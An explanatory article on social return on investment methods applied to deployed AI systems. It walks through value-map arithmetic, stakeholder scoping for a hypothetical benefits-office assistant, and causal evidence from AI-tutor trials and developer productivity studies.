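# Social return on investment for deployed AI systems: pricing benefits and harms, and how far to trust the prices

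## What social return on investment is and how the ratio is built

Social return on investment (SROI) is a method for estimating the monetary value of an activity's good and bad effects on people's lives and comparing it with what the activity cost. An analyst asks the people affected what changed for them, measures the changes, puts a price on each, and subtracts the value of any change the activity did not cause. The SROI ratio is the remaining value divided by the investment. A ratio of 3:1 means each pound invested produced an estimated three pounds of social value.

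Charities and public bodies have used the method mostly for programmes such as job training and care for older people. The same steps could apply to a deployed AI system, such as a chatbot that answers tenants' questions for a housing association. Some of its effects, such as the staff hours it saves, have market prices. For others, such as a tenant's anxiety after a wrong answer about eviction, the analyst has to choose a money figure. The ratio counts both kinds in pounds, so a reader who sees only the ratio cannot tell how much of it depends on the figures the analyst chose.

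### Origins

The Roberts Enterprise Development Fund (REDF), a philanthropic fund in San Francisco, developed social return on investment (SROI) in 1996. It wanted to judge requests for capital grants from the non-profit organisations it supported, according to *The social return on investment model* (Corvo, Pastore and colleagues, 2022), a review of 284 academic studies. REDF had begun with ordinary cost-benefit analysis but moved on because it wanted to ask more broadly who receives a return and what counts as one, according to *A bibliometric analysis of the social return on investment* (Gutiérrez-Nieto, Camón-Cala and colleagues, 2025). In 2004 the Hewlett Foundation supported a working group of American and European practitioners who revised the method. They took two ideas from AccountAbility, which writes accountability standards: the people who experience the effects should help decide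 which effects matter, and someone should check the finished report.

The New Economics Foundation, a London think tank, led the work from 2004. It published guides in 2007 and 2008. The second had fewer steps and more ready-made prices, for organisations with little money for evaluation. A 2008 British government programme then paid for a common handbook, which the Cabinet Office published in 2009 as *A guide to Social Return on Investment*. The revised edition, Nicholls, Lawlor and colleagues (2012), remains the basic manual. In 2015 the practitioners' network behind the guide merged with a similar association to form Social Value International, which now maintains the method's principles.

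Academic interest in SROI came late. Gutiérrez-Nieto and colleagues counted fewer than two papers a year from 2004 to 2014 and 33 a year from 2015 to 2022. The method is now routine in Britain's charity sector. SROI and cost-benefit analysis were the most common methods among the 56 studies in the UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of valuation methods for civil society* (2025).

### Principles and stages

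The handbook set out seven principles. Social Value International added an eighth in 2021, and Social Value UK's *Social Value International Announce New Principle 8* (2022) marked its public launch the following July. In Social Value International's *Standards for Applying the Principles of Social Value* (2026) the list runs as follows:

1. Involve stakeholders: the people affected help decide what the analyst measures and how.
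2. Understand what changes: find and measure the good and bad outcomes, including those nobody intended.
3. Value what matters: weigh each outcome by its importance to the people who experience it.
4. Only include what is material: concentrate on outcomes that could change a decision, and always give priority to negative ones.
5. Do not overclaim: count only the change that the activity caused.
6. Be transparent: publish the data, judgements and assumptions, and discuss the findings with those affected.
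7. Verify the result: have the people affected and someone independent review it.
8. Be responsive: use the evidence to make timely decisions that improve people's wellbeing.

The organisation that receives the study is mainly responsible for following the eighth principle, because only it can make the changes the analyst recommends.

A 2014 revision widened the third principle to allow valuations in something other than money, so an organisation can now follow all eight principles without pricing any outcome. For an SROI analysis, however, the standards require the analyst to express every input and every well-defined outcome in money, because the ratio can't be calculated otherwise. They standardise the process but leave the metrics to the practitioner's judgement, so two careful analysts can follow them exactly and arrive at different ratios for the same project.

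The handbook divides the work into six stages:

1. Set the scope and identify the stakeholders.
2. Map the outcomes, showing how the activity leads to each.
3. Find evidence for the outcomes and give them a value.
4. Establish how much of each outcome the activity caused.
5. Calculate the ratio and test its sensitivity to the assumptions.
6. Report the result and build the lessons into practice.

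An analyst can go through these stages after the event, using data on what happened (an evaluative study), or beforehand, using estimates (a forecast). Both produce a ratio in the same form, but a forecast ratio is only as reliable as the estimates of what people will experience.

### The arithmetic

The calculation takes place in a value map, a table that lists the outcomes for each stakeholder with their quantity, price and adjustments. For each outcome, the value in the first year is:

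quantity × financial proxy × (1 − deadweight) × (1 − attribution) × (1 − displacement)

Quantity is usually the number of people who experienced the change. The financial proxy is the amount of money assigned to one unit of that change, such as one person's relief from loneliness for a year.

Deadweight is the share of the outcome that would have happened anyway, since some lonely people find company without help. Attribution is the share that other people or organisations caused, such as a visiting service that calls on the same people. Some studies use the word for the opposite share, the part that the activity itself caused, so readers have to check which meaning a figure like "attribution 70%" has. Displacement is the share that moved from elsewhere, such as when a new club draws its members from another club nearby. Social Value International also counts under displacement any harm that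 the benefits cause elsewhere. A percentage deduction can reduce a benefit to zero at most, so a harm larger than the benefit needs its own row.

The three deductions multiply, so each applies to what remains after the previous one. Deadweight of 20% and attribution of 25% leave 0.8 × 0.75, or 60% of the outcome, whereas adding the two percentages would leave 55%. An interviewer who asks people how much of a change was due to others should therefore say whether the question covers the whole change or only the part that would not have happened anyway.

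Many outcomes last beyond the first year. Drop-off is the yearly rate at which an outcome fades, and discounting reduces later sums because people generally count a pound next year as worth less than a pound today. The discount applies even to an outcome that never fades. For year *t*:

value in year *t* = first-year value × (1 − drop-off)^(*t* − 1)

present value = value in year *t* ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

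The SROI ratio is the sum of these present values over all outcomes, with harms counted as negative, divided by the present value of the investment.

Take an invented lunch club for older people who live alone. It costs £20,000, paid at the start, and runs for one year.

| Outcome | Quantity | Financial proxy | Deadweight | Attribution | Displacement | First-year value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
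| Members feel less lonely | 40 | £1,500 | 20% | 25% | 10% | £32,400 |
| Relatives gain free time | 25 | £400 | 10% | 20% | 0% | £7,200 |
| Volunteers feel strained | 6 | −£500 | 0% | 20% | 0% | −£2,400 |

The first-year total is £37,200. If only the members' outcome lasts into a second year, with a drop-off of 50%, it adds £16,200. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the two sums are worth £35,942 and £15,123 today, or £51,065 together. Dividing that by the £20,000 investment gives a ratio of 2.55.

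About nine tenths of that total comes from the first row. If the analyst had priced relief from loneliness at £750 instead of £1,500, the ratio would have been 1.39. Raising the first row's deadweight from 20% to 60% would have had the same effect, since either change halves the row's value. The ratio is therefore as sensitive to a guess about causation as to a guess about price.

The ratio can vary much more in real studies. *Saskatoon, Saskatchewan's safe consumption site provides a sizeable social and economic return* reports a ratio of 4.44 for a site where people use drugs under supervision. The analysts had valued a human life at 22,229 Canadian dollars, apparently the price of a single year in good health. When they instead used a value of a statistical life of 5.1 million dollars, the ratio rose to 851.49. A value of a statistical life is the total people would pay for small risk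 reductions that add up to one expected death avoided. The analysts chose the lower figure to be conservative, though one year's price is an odd substitute for the value of a whole life. The arithmetic is sound in both versions, and the ratios differ because of the price put on a life.

The deductions often have weak support too. *Exploring the Impact of Digital Peer Support Services on Meeting Unmet Needs*, an evaluation of an online peer-support chat for employees, found no displacement because employees had no such after-hours chat before. But the chat could still have drawn people away from other kinds of help. Sillcox, Shapiro and Rodriguez-Barizonte (2026), in *Social return on investment of interventions supporting aging in place*, reviewed studies of programmes that help older people stay in their own homes. They found consistently positive ratios, but weakly justified figures for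 proxies, deadweight, displacement and drop-off. The programmes may well be good, but when the inputs are this loose, agreement among the ratios is weaker evidence than it looks. Corvo and colleagues, borrowing an earlier critic's phrase, call the general problem an "illusion of precision".

### SROI and cost-benefit analysis

*Beyond social prescribing*, the protocol for a review of health and social care studies, describes SROI as a principles-based method of cost-benefit analysis. The description fits the arithmetic, since both methods price gains and losses, discount the later ones and compare the total with the cost. Both can also cover everyone affected, including people who never use the service, whereas ordinary return on investment covers only returns to the organisation that invests. For example, the Australian Government's *Measure return on investment*, a page of advice for organisations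 thinking of buying AI, includes staff and customer satisfaction among the returns, but only as part of what the buyer gains.

SROI differs from cost-benefit analysis mainly in where the analyst starts. A cost-benefit analyst usually begins with a list of effects drawn from economic theory and earlier evaluations, while an SROI analyst begins by asking the people affected what changed and uses their answers to shape the list. This can reveal outcomes that no planner thought of, such as the strain on the lunch club's volunteers. It can also miss effects that people do not notice or do not connect with the activity.

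Cost-benefit analysis is also expected to be more rigorous than SROI. Gutiérrez-Nieto and colleagues note that governments apply it carefully because they use it to make decisions about taxpayers' money, while an SROI study need only be "good enough" for the decision at hand. A rough study can be enough for a club manager deciding whether to open on Tuesdays, but problems arise if somebody later quotes its ratio in a bid for national funding.

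Cost-benefit analysts often report net present value, which is benefits minus costs, whereas SROI leads with a ratio. The ratio depends on whether a negative item is subtracted from the benefits or added to the investment. If the lunch club's analyst counted the volunteers' strain as part of the investment instead of as a negative outcome, the ratio would fall from 2.55 to 2.39, but the net present value would stay at £31,065.

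A ratio also doesn't show scale. The British Institute for Social Value's *Reports Database* includes a study of workshops for 48 professional women in Zambia, with a ratio of 12.01, and a study of a service for patients with cleft lip and related conditions in northern Thailand, with a ratio of 4.38. The workshops had a net present value of about 436,000 US dollars, while the Thai service's was about 77 million baht, or roughly two million dollars. Even practitioners confuse net value with total value. The summary of SomosVoz, a Spanish programme for vulnerable children in the same database, gives €5.25 million as the social value net of the investment. But dividing that sum by the €1.56 million invested yields the summary's ratio of 3.37, so it must be the total before subtracting the investment.

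*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026), which proposes judging AI systems by their return in human flourishing, warns that SROI results can be sensitive to the choice of valuation, attribution, counterfactual and discount rate. This is true, but a cost-benefit analysis of the same activity would be sensitive to the same choices. The paper recommends keeping the separate dimensions and stakeholder groups visible beside any total, which an SROI analyst can also do by publishing the value map.

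### Using AI for SROI, and SROI for AI

Using AI to help carry out an SROI study is different from carrying out an SROI study of an AI system. The first is now common among practitioners. Social Value International's *AI & social value* reports on a June 2026 survey of Australian practitioners, which found that AI use was widespread but that most respondents felt only somewhat confident with it. The organisation says AI should support human listening and judgement and never replace them. It is particularly worried about software that prices a change in someone's life without anyone having spoken to that person. It is preparing guidance for digital tools said to measure social value, and a graded scheme for accrediting them.

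Using an AI system in the analysis does not make that system the subject of the valuation. If an analyst uses a language model to sort interview transcripts from a food bank, the result is still a study of the food bank.

Published SROI studies of AI deployments are rare. Recent entries in the ISV database cover residential care in Taiwan, a youth programme in Istanbul and the projects in Zambia, Thailand and Spain, but none values an AI system. The Thai project built a patient information system as part of a wider reorganisation of care.

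The most relevant published work concerns related technologies. *Home Automation for Adults With Disability Following an Injury* is a plan for a study of equipment that lets injured people control their homes. Results for the peer-support chat range from $1.66 of value per dollar for loneliness to $2.58 for sadness, but human moderators run the chat. The closest work is an SROI analysis of NESTORE, which *Hi This Is NESTORE, Your Personal Assistant* presents as a personalised coach for healthy ageing that uses connected devices.

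## Deciding what is valued and whose effects count

A hypothetical benefits office deploys an AI assistant to answer claimants' questions and flag claims that look fraudulent for staff to check. Before pricing an hour of a claimant's time, the analyst has to decide what to study, what to compare it with, how long a period to cover and whom the study is for.

### Setting the scope

An SROI study needs to evaluate a deployment, meaning one system used for one purpose in one setting, here the handling of claims at one office. Evaluating only the model, the trained software that many products can run on, is not enough, because the same model can help claimants in one office and mislead them in another.

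Some effects, though, come from the model as a whole. Workers labelled its training data, and power plants burned fuel to supply electricity for its training, before the office signed a contract. The analyst can leave these effects out because they have already happened, or assign the office a share in proportion to its use. Leaving them out ignores that purchases like this one pay for the next round of training. Assigning a share is more complete but requires usage figures that the supplier may not release.

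A study may also cover only some of a system's functions. If the office's system both answers questions and flags suspected fraud, a study of the question-answering alone leaves out the harm to people wrongly flagged. The ratio improves, although nothing has changed for them. If one contract and one budget pay for both functions, the study should cover both.

The comparator is the alternative against which the analyst measures change. It might be the office as it used to run, the same office with more staff, or a simpler program that handles only routine questions. Suppose caseworkers used to flag 50 innocent people a year and an assistant now flags 40. The assistant prevents ten false accusations a year compared with the old practice, but harms 40 people compared with an office that makes no fraud checks. The 40 may also be different people from the 50, in which case 50 people are better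 off than under the old practice, 40 are worse off, and the value map needs a row for each group.

It is easiest to compare with the past, because the office has records of it, but this can overstate the assistant's benefit. If the office would otherwise have spent the money on more staff, claimants would have got their payments sooner anyway.

The period a study covers matters because effects arrive at different times. Claimants save time from the first week, but someone wrongly flagged may wait many months for an appeal, so a study that stops after a year may count the savings and miss part of the harm. A short study can also make the assistant look worse than it is, because much of the harm from job losses may come in the first year, while the office saves on wages for longer.

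The risks also change as the technology does. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tracked Reddit posts about AI harms from January 2025 to June 2026. Posts about the privacy and security risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, rose steeply in early 2026 as agents spread. If the office's supplier gives the assistant new capabilities halfway through a study, figures collected before the change may not apply after it.

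Whoever commissions the study can influence all these choices. The office has reason to ask about staff costs and waiting times, whereas a welfare charity would probably start with the false accusations. According to *Stakeholder prioritization and accounting for social value* (2015), whether an SROI study considers a particular group depends partly on managers' beliefs about what counts as knowledge and on the organisation's material conditions. Social Value UK (2015), the practitioners' network now called the Institute for Social Value, warned that organisations free to choose their own approach may count only the good outcomes they intended.

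The commissioner's viewpoint also affects what counts as a saving. When the office stops a payment, it gains the amount the claimant loses. This is a saving for the office, but the gain and loss cancel out across everyone affected, unless the analyst decides not to count a fraudster's loss.

### Who is affected

Social Value International asks analysts to identify every group that the activity affects or might affect. They should then look for subgroups whose results differ, for example by age, income or location. A first list for the benefits office, without prices, might look like this:

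| Stakeholder | Outcome | Where the analyst can start looking |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who use the assistant | They spend less time getting answers | Records of calls and chats |
| Claimants whose claims go through faster | They receive their money sooner | Payment records |
| Call-centre staff | Some lose their jobs | Personnel records and the union |
| People wrongly flagged | They face a fraud check, and perhaps a late payment, although they did nothing wrong | A recheck of flagged claims |
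| People living near the power plants that supply the data centre | They breathe more polluted air | The data centre's location and electricity supply |

One person can appear in several rows. For example, a claimant may get a quick answer and then be wrongly flagged. Averages within a row can also mislead, because claimants who struggle with written English may lose time with the assistant even if claimants save time on average.

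Social Value International accepts interviews with a small sample of people for routine decisions that an organisation can easily reverse, and expects larger and more representative samples when more is at stake. In either case the sample should include people from every affected group, because a survey of 1,000 satisfied claimants can't replace interviews with a dozen people the system wrongly flagged.

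### Finding people who do not come forward

Many people whom the system has misjudged don't know it. Someone whose payment is late may never learn that software flagged the claim, and appeal records cover only people who found out and objected. So the analyst should draw a random sample of all flagged claims, have experienced staff recheck them, and interview the people whose claims turn out to be sound. This still misses anyone who never claimed because the assistant wrongly told them they were not eligible. To find them, the analyst can sample conversations that led to no claim, or ask charities that advise people on benefits.

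Data labellers, who tag the examples a model learns from, often work for outside contractors. Their pay and injuries may belong in the account, but the office has no record of who they are. The analyst can ask the supplier which firms did the work and in which countries, then approach workers' organisations there. The office has the most leverage to get an answer before it signs the contract.

Social Value International's definition of social value includes people whom the activity will affect later, but nobody can interview future users. Recent claimants can stand in for them, as can people likely to need benefits soon, such as workers at a factory about to close.

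Public complaints can reveal affected groups that nobody thought to list. Rowe and colleagues used a language model to find 575,000 posts about AI harms among 5.7 million Reddit posts and sort them into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. Some of the harms, such as pay algorithms treating gig workers unfairly, were missing from the expert-made list they used for comparison. Some people feared that a doctor or someone else had entered their details into an AI tool without consent, so they could be harmed without using the tool themselves.

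However, the number of posts is a poor guide to how common a harm is. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Claimants without internet access, for whom an online assistant may work worst, are unlikely to appear at all. When the researchers checked 50 of the posts the language model had selected, about 15 did not describe an AI harm.

### Asking others to imagine the harms

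If the system is not yet running, or the analyst can't reach the people affected, other people can try to imagine the effects. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tested a structured way of doing this for AI systems that diagnose disease or help to hire staff. GPT-4 drafted lists of stakeholders, which the researchers cut to four for each field: the patient or job applicant, marginalised groups of patients or applicants, the system's developer, and the healthcare institution or company. They combined these with five sources of bias, such as training data that underrepresents part of the population, to make 40 short scenarios. Each of 251 students at two European universities read two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for all 40, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

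Respondents chose damage to health and wellbeing as the top or joint top harm to patients for every source of bias, with 47% to 80% selecting it. For job applicants, the most common answer was usually a lost opportunity. Respondents also expected harm to developers, such as a loss of control when a hiring system is used in a setting they did not design it for. The evidence that different biases lead to different harms was weaker, because only one of the eight stakeholder groups, marginalised patients, showed a difference that was statistically significant at the 5% level.

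A benefits office could use the same exercise to draft questions before it deploys the assistant, but the method would miss some of the people in the table above. No scenario was written from the position of doctors or recruiters, who would work with such systems every day. The researchers also left out society-wide harms, including environmental damage, because these are hard to trace to particular design decisions. Most of the students studied computing or related subjects and were imagining someone else's position. Some chose violence as a harm in scenarios that contained none. Their answers can suggest outcomes to investigate but are not evidence of how many people experience them.

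### Gaps in published evaluations

An analyst might hope to find the missing effects in published evaluations of the underlying model. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They looked for seven topics:

| Topic | Developers' release reports with no evaluation | Outside evaluations |
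|---|---|---|
| Working conditions of data labellers and content moderators | 91.9% | 0 |
| Privacy | 82.8% | 162 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 67.2% | 465 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65.1% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 58.6% | 154 |
| Financial costs | 53.8% | 164 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50.0% | 1,388 |

The last column counts each model separately, so a single source that tests ten models counts ten times.

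The researchers also scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 to 3. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but part of this gap comes from the scoring method. The researchers gave developers a zero for every topic they skipped in a release report, but appear to have scored outsiders only on topics they covered.

Outsiders have done a lot to fill the gap on bias but nothing on labelling work, which would require facts that only developers hold. They face a similar obstacle with pollution. One complaint in the researchers' interviews with developers was that some computing providers will not disclose even a data centre's zip code. Without a location, an analyst can't work out which power plants supply the data centre or who lives near them. Developers' own reporting on environmental costs has also declined since late 2023.

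Even complete evaluations of the model would not be enough for the benefits office. Reuel and colleagues looked at models apart from any deployment, so they did not cover wider effects such as job losses and inequality. They also recorded only whether an evaluation existed and how detailed it was, not whether it was sound. Even if a developer shows that its model treats names from different ethnic groups alike, the assistant could still flag more innocent people from one group because of patterns in the office's past fraud cases. The office therefore has to measure wrongful flags itself.

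### Choosing which outcomes to keep

The list of possible outcomes soon grows too long to measure in full. Social Value International's *Standard on applying Principle 4* treats information as material if leaving it out would change a stakeholder's decision about the activity. The outcomes have not yet been priced, so the analyst has to judge materiality from rough estimates of how many people each outcome affects, how strongly and for how long.

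Wrongful flags pass the test even if they are rare, because a false accusation can be serious enough to change someone's view of the whole system. Pollution is harder to judge. The electricity used to answer one office's questions may be too little to change any decision about that office, but the total across all the model's customers could matter to a government planning new data centres. An outcome that is immaterial for one deployment can therefore still be material for the model as a whole. An analyst who leaves out such an outcome should publish the rough estimate behind that decision, so that others can add up the effects of many deployments.

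Precise measurement doesn't help if the analyst has chosen the wrong outcome. Social Value UK's *one way or another* warns that researchers sometimes run randomised trials on changes they selected without asking anyone affected. A trial could show that the assistant shortens calls, but claimants might care most about whether its answers are right.

### Can the people affected decide what counts?

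According to Social Value International's *Principle 1*, the people who experience a change are best placed to describe it. In *The Seven Principle Problems of SROI* (2015), the economist Daniel Fujiwara questioned how far this principle applies, objecting that some stakeholders cannot be consulted, others are poorly informed, and some people value outcomes that do not affect them.

A baby whose parents' payment stops can't answer a questionnaire, and neither can someone not yet born. Parents, doctors or recent claimants can answer for them, but the result then depends on their judgement, and the analyst should note this in the value map.

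Poor information is a bigger problem when assessing an AI system than a lunch club, whose members know whether they feel lonely. A claimant may not know that software flagged the claim, and someone with asthma can't tell whether a distant data centre has made it worse. The people affected know best what a change is like to live with, but the analyst needs records, experiments or air-quality models to find out what caused it. Social Value International's standards allow for this by requiring that the views of those affected inform the analysis, while leaving the practitioner responsible for the final choices.

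Fujiwara's third objection concerns non-use value, the value people place on an outcome that does not directly affect them. Someone who will never claim benefits may still care that the state does not accuse innocent people of fraud. Social Value UK replied that non-use value belongs in the account if it is material and stakeholders experience it. It acknowledged that there might be no SROI study that had included non-use value, and said it had not checked.

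The reply accepts non-use value in principle but leaves a practical problem. An analyst who finds stakeholders by asking whose lives have changed will miss people who value the outcome even though their own lives have not changed. Finding them would take a survey of the general public, and the public is so large that its total value could outweigh every other outcome. If 40 million adults each valued fair treatment of claimants at 50p a year, the total would be £20 million, though few of them would have had this one office in mind. Some would also value strictness towards fraud, which could reduce the total. And if people care because they sympathise with the accused, adding their concern to the accused's own distress may count part of the harm twice. An analyst who includes non-use value should therefore show it on a separate line, so that readers can see the ratio with and without it.

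## Measuring what changed and how much the AI system caused

Suppose the benefits office settled 50% of claims within ten days before it introduced the assistant, and 70% a year later. These figures alone don't show how much of the increase the assistant caused, because the office may also have hired staff or received fewer claims. The analyst needs to estimate the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the assistant. Social Value International's *Draft Standard for Principle 5*, a 2021 consultation text on overclaiming, has the analyst first decide how much rigour is appropriate and then assess the counterfactual, attribution and displacement.

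### Asking people what would have happened anyway

The cheapest method is to ask claimants whether they would have got an answer just as quickly without the assistant. If 30 out of 100 say yes, the analyst enters 30% as deadweight. Claimants may also mention things that office records don't contain, such as a daughter who used to fill in their forms.

Fujiwara (2015) also criticized how SROI analysts infer causes. Self-reports are likely to overstate impact. People don't see what would have happened without the assistant, so they tend to compare the present with the past and credit the assistant with improvements that would have come anyway. Some want to please the interviewer or protect a service they like. Claimants who gave up on the assistant are also harder to find than those who still use it.

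The share of a benefit that would have happened anyway lies between 0% and 100%, so deducting it can only credit the assistant with some benefit or none. The deduction therefore cannot show that the assistant made things worse, even if it did.

Social Value UK replied that the question can still help an organisation improve. For example, if claimants who have help at home gain little from the assistant, the office can direct it to those who don't. It said most organisations otherwise rely on imperfect information and "gut feeling", but agreed that public policy evaluation needs more rigour and that analysts needed more guidance on overclaiming. This defence works only if people can tell where a system helps most, even when they misjudge how much it helps overall.

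### How well developers judged their own speed

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has compared people's beliefs about AI with measured results (METR, 2026). Between February and June 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source software developers. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each one took.

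The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%. An analyst who relied on the developers' later estimate would have recorded 20 hours saved for every 100 hours of work, when the tools had added 19. To correct this through the deadweight column, the analyst would have to enter 195%.

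The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026. In August 2025 it began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

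METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people.

The second experiment offers some support for Social Value UK's reply. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. So the developers seem to have had some idea where AI would help most. For the benefits office, this suggests using interviews to decide which groups of claimants to study separately, and estimating the deadweight some other way.

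### Benchmarks and difference-in-differences

A benchmark is a figure for similar people or organisations elsewhere. If the national share of claims settled within ten days rose by 6 percentage points while the office's rose by 20, the analyst might put deadweight at 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. This accounts for nationwide changes, such as a fall in unemployment, but not for anything unusual about this office.

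Comparing users with non-users has a similar weakness. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor that schools in Deer Valley, Arizona, offered to 6,000 pupils. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread.) But the pupils who practised more might have been more motivated, and might have scored higher even without Goblins.

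More complex statistics do not necessarily solve this problem. *What's So Social About Social Return on Investment?* (2019) reviewed evaluations of microfinance, which provides small loans and other financial services to poor people. The paper concluded that the sector struggles to establish its effect on customers despite using sophisticated methods, partly because customers choose whether to sign up.

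Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose a second benefits office has no assistant, and its share of claims settled within ten days rose from 48% to 58% over the same year:

effect = (70 − 50) − (58 − 48) = 10 percentage points

By this estimate, half of the first office's 20-point rise would have happened anyway, so deadweight is 50%. Any permanent difference between the offices cancels out. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the assistant, both offices would have changed by the same amount. This assumption would be wrong if the first office bought the assistant because a bad year had left it with a backlog. That office would probably have recovered anyway, and the analyst would credit the assistant with the recovery. Checking whether the two offices moved together in earlier years helps, but cannot prove that they would have kept doing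 so.

Researchers can combine the method with randomisation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 science, technology, engineering and mathematics classes whose instructors had designed their own AI tools. It compared results before and after the tools arrived, using assessments that students took without AI. Testing without AI matters because a student can hand in better homework with AI without having learned more.

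### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the system. With enough participants, the groups with and without it will be alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured, such as motivation. A later difference between them is an estimate of what the system caused. The benefits office could run such a trial by giving the assistant to a random half of new claimants.

Participants can still bias the comparison by dropping out. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials in which pupils revising for GCSE science, an exam usually taken at 16 in England, either used an AI tutor called Medly or revised as usual. The Medly group scored 0.33 standard deviations higher, but 33.2% of the comparison group and 27.7% of the Medly group missed the final test. If the comparison group lost more of its able pupils, dropout rather than Medly caused part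 of the difference.

People in the two groups can also affect each other. Suppose every claim takes ten days until caseworkers start dealing first with claims the assistant helped prepare. Those claims now take eight days and the others twelve. The trial shows a benefit of four days, but the average wait hasn't changed. The faster claims gained two days at the expense of the slower ones, so displacement is 100%. Randomising whole offices instead of individual claimants could avoid this error.

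### Three trials of AI tutors

Even a good trial measures the effect of only one deployment, and another deployment may have the opposite effect. Three trials of AI tutors published in 2026 had very different results.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned half of 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone to use Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot that mostly asks guiding questions. Teachers planned the lessons, and students worked in pairs on a shared device. Google was testing its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which students had used Guided Learning.

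In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied remedial maths sessions in Tennessee. They randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school to practise on the Khan Academy website with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers.

In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose some of the University of Maryland instructors who taught the same or similar courses and gave their students access to a study assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew on course materials.

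| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,763 students in 12 schools | 18 schools over two years | 2,379 students and 30 instructors |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other maths software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Use of the AI | 69% of students used it for at least 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
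| Average effect, in standard deviations | +0.26 in maths after eight weeks of lessons | +0.06 to +0.08 in maths per school year | −0.37 in final grades within the same course, −0.29 across all courses |

The gain in Sierra Leone would move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile, though the confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations. Stronger students gained most, and the estimates imply that a student who began one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06 standard deviations.

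In Tennessee the AI tutor may have added nothing, since Oreopoulos and Low found that the gains resembled those from Khan Academy practice without one. Students sent Khanmigo a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts.

The Maryland result is harder to believe. Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that such a large effect is odd for a tool few students used. If the 15% who tried it accounted for the whole overall loss of 0.29 standard deviations, their grades would have fallen by almost two standard deviations on average. Liu and colleagues also found that students with access took less part in online course activities, but most of those students never opened the assistant. The instructors may have changed how they taught,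 or the result may be partly chance, since the study had only 30 instructors and the estimate across all courses is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The three trials differ in country, age group, subject and type of test, so they cannot show which feature of a deployment matters. An earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), described by Oreopoulos and Low, provides clearer evidence. Some high-school students had unrestricted access to GPT-4, and others had a version limited to tutoring-style guidance. Students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams taken without AI. The restricted version avoided this harm. Because the setting was the same for both groups, the difference came from the tool's design. An analyst should therefore not reuse an effect measured in another deployment just because it uses the same model.

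### Putting a measured effect into the value map

A trial or a difference-in-differences study already measures the difference from a comparison group. An analyst who enters that result as the quantity should set deadweight to zero, because a further deduction would subtract the change that would have happened anyway a second time.

The effect estimate must also apply to everyone it is multiplied by. In Tennessee's second year, the effect was about 0.08 standard deviations for all students assigned to the programme, including those who later left remedial maths. For a full year of active participation, the estimate was 0.14. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan, who founded and runs Khan Academy, focuses on the second figure. He describes it accurately, but an analyst who multiplied it by the number of students assigned would overstate the total gain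 by three quarters.

Randomisation only partly settles **attribution**. It removes outside influences that affect both groups equally, such as a new national curriculum, but it does not separate the AI's effect from the effects of whatever came with it. In Sierra Leone, students with Gemini also had shared devices, structured lessons and a field monitor at each school who fixed technical problems. If the analyst counts only the cost of Gemini as the investment, they need to deduct the gain due to other contributors, which might be most of it. If the investment includes the devices, the monitors and the teachers' time, no deduction for them is needed because the ratio describes the whole package.

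Measuring how much of a change the AI caused requires a comparison in which only the AI differs. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), researchers randomly gave more than 6,000 pupils the same maths software with or without AI support, then tested them a week later. The Tennessee trial could not isolate the tutor's effect because many pupils in the comparison group used different software.

Trials often do not measure **displacement**. If pupils learn more maths because their school has cut history lessons, a maths test will not show the loss. The Sierra Leone programme used existing maths periods, so displacement is less likely there. For the benefits office, the analyst should check whether money or staff time for the assistant came from another service.

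### When the AI and its alternatives change

People in a comparison group increasingly use other AI tools. Students at Maryland without the study assistant could still use ChatGPT, and some claimants would ask a public chatbot if the office had no assistant. This use would happen without the assistant, so it belongs in the counterfactual. The resulting estimate helps an office decide whether to buy the assistant, but it doesn't measure the effect of AI compared with no AI.

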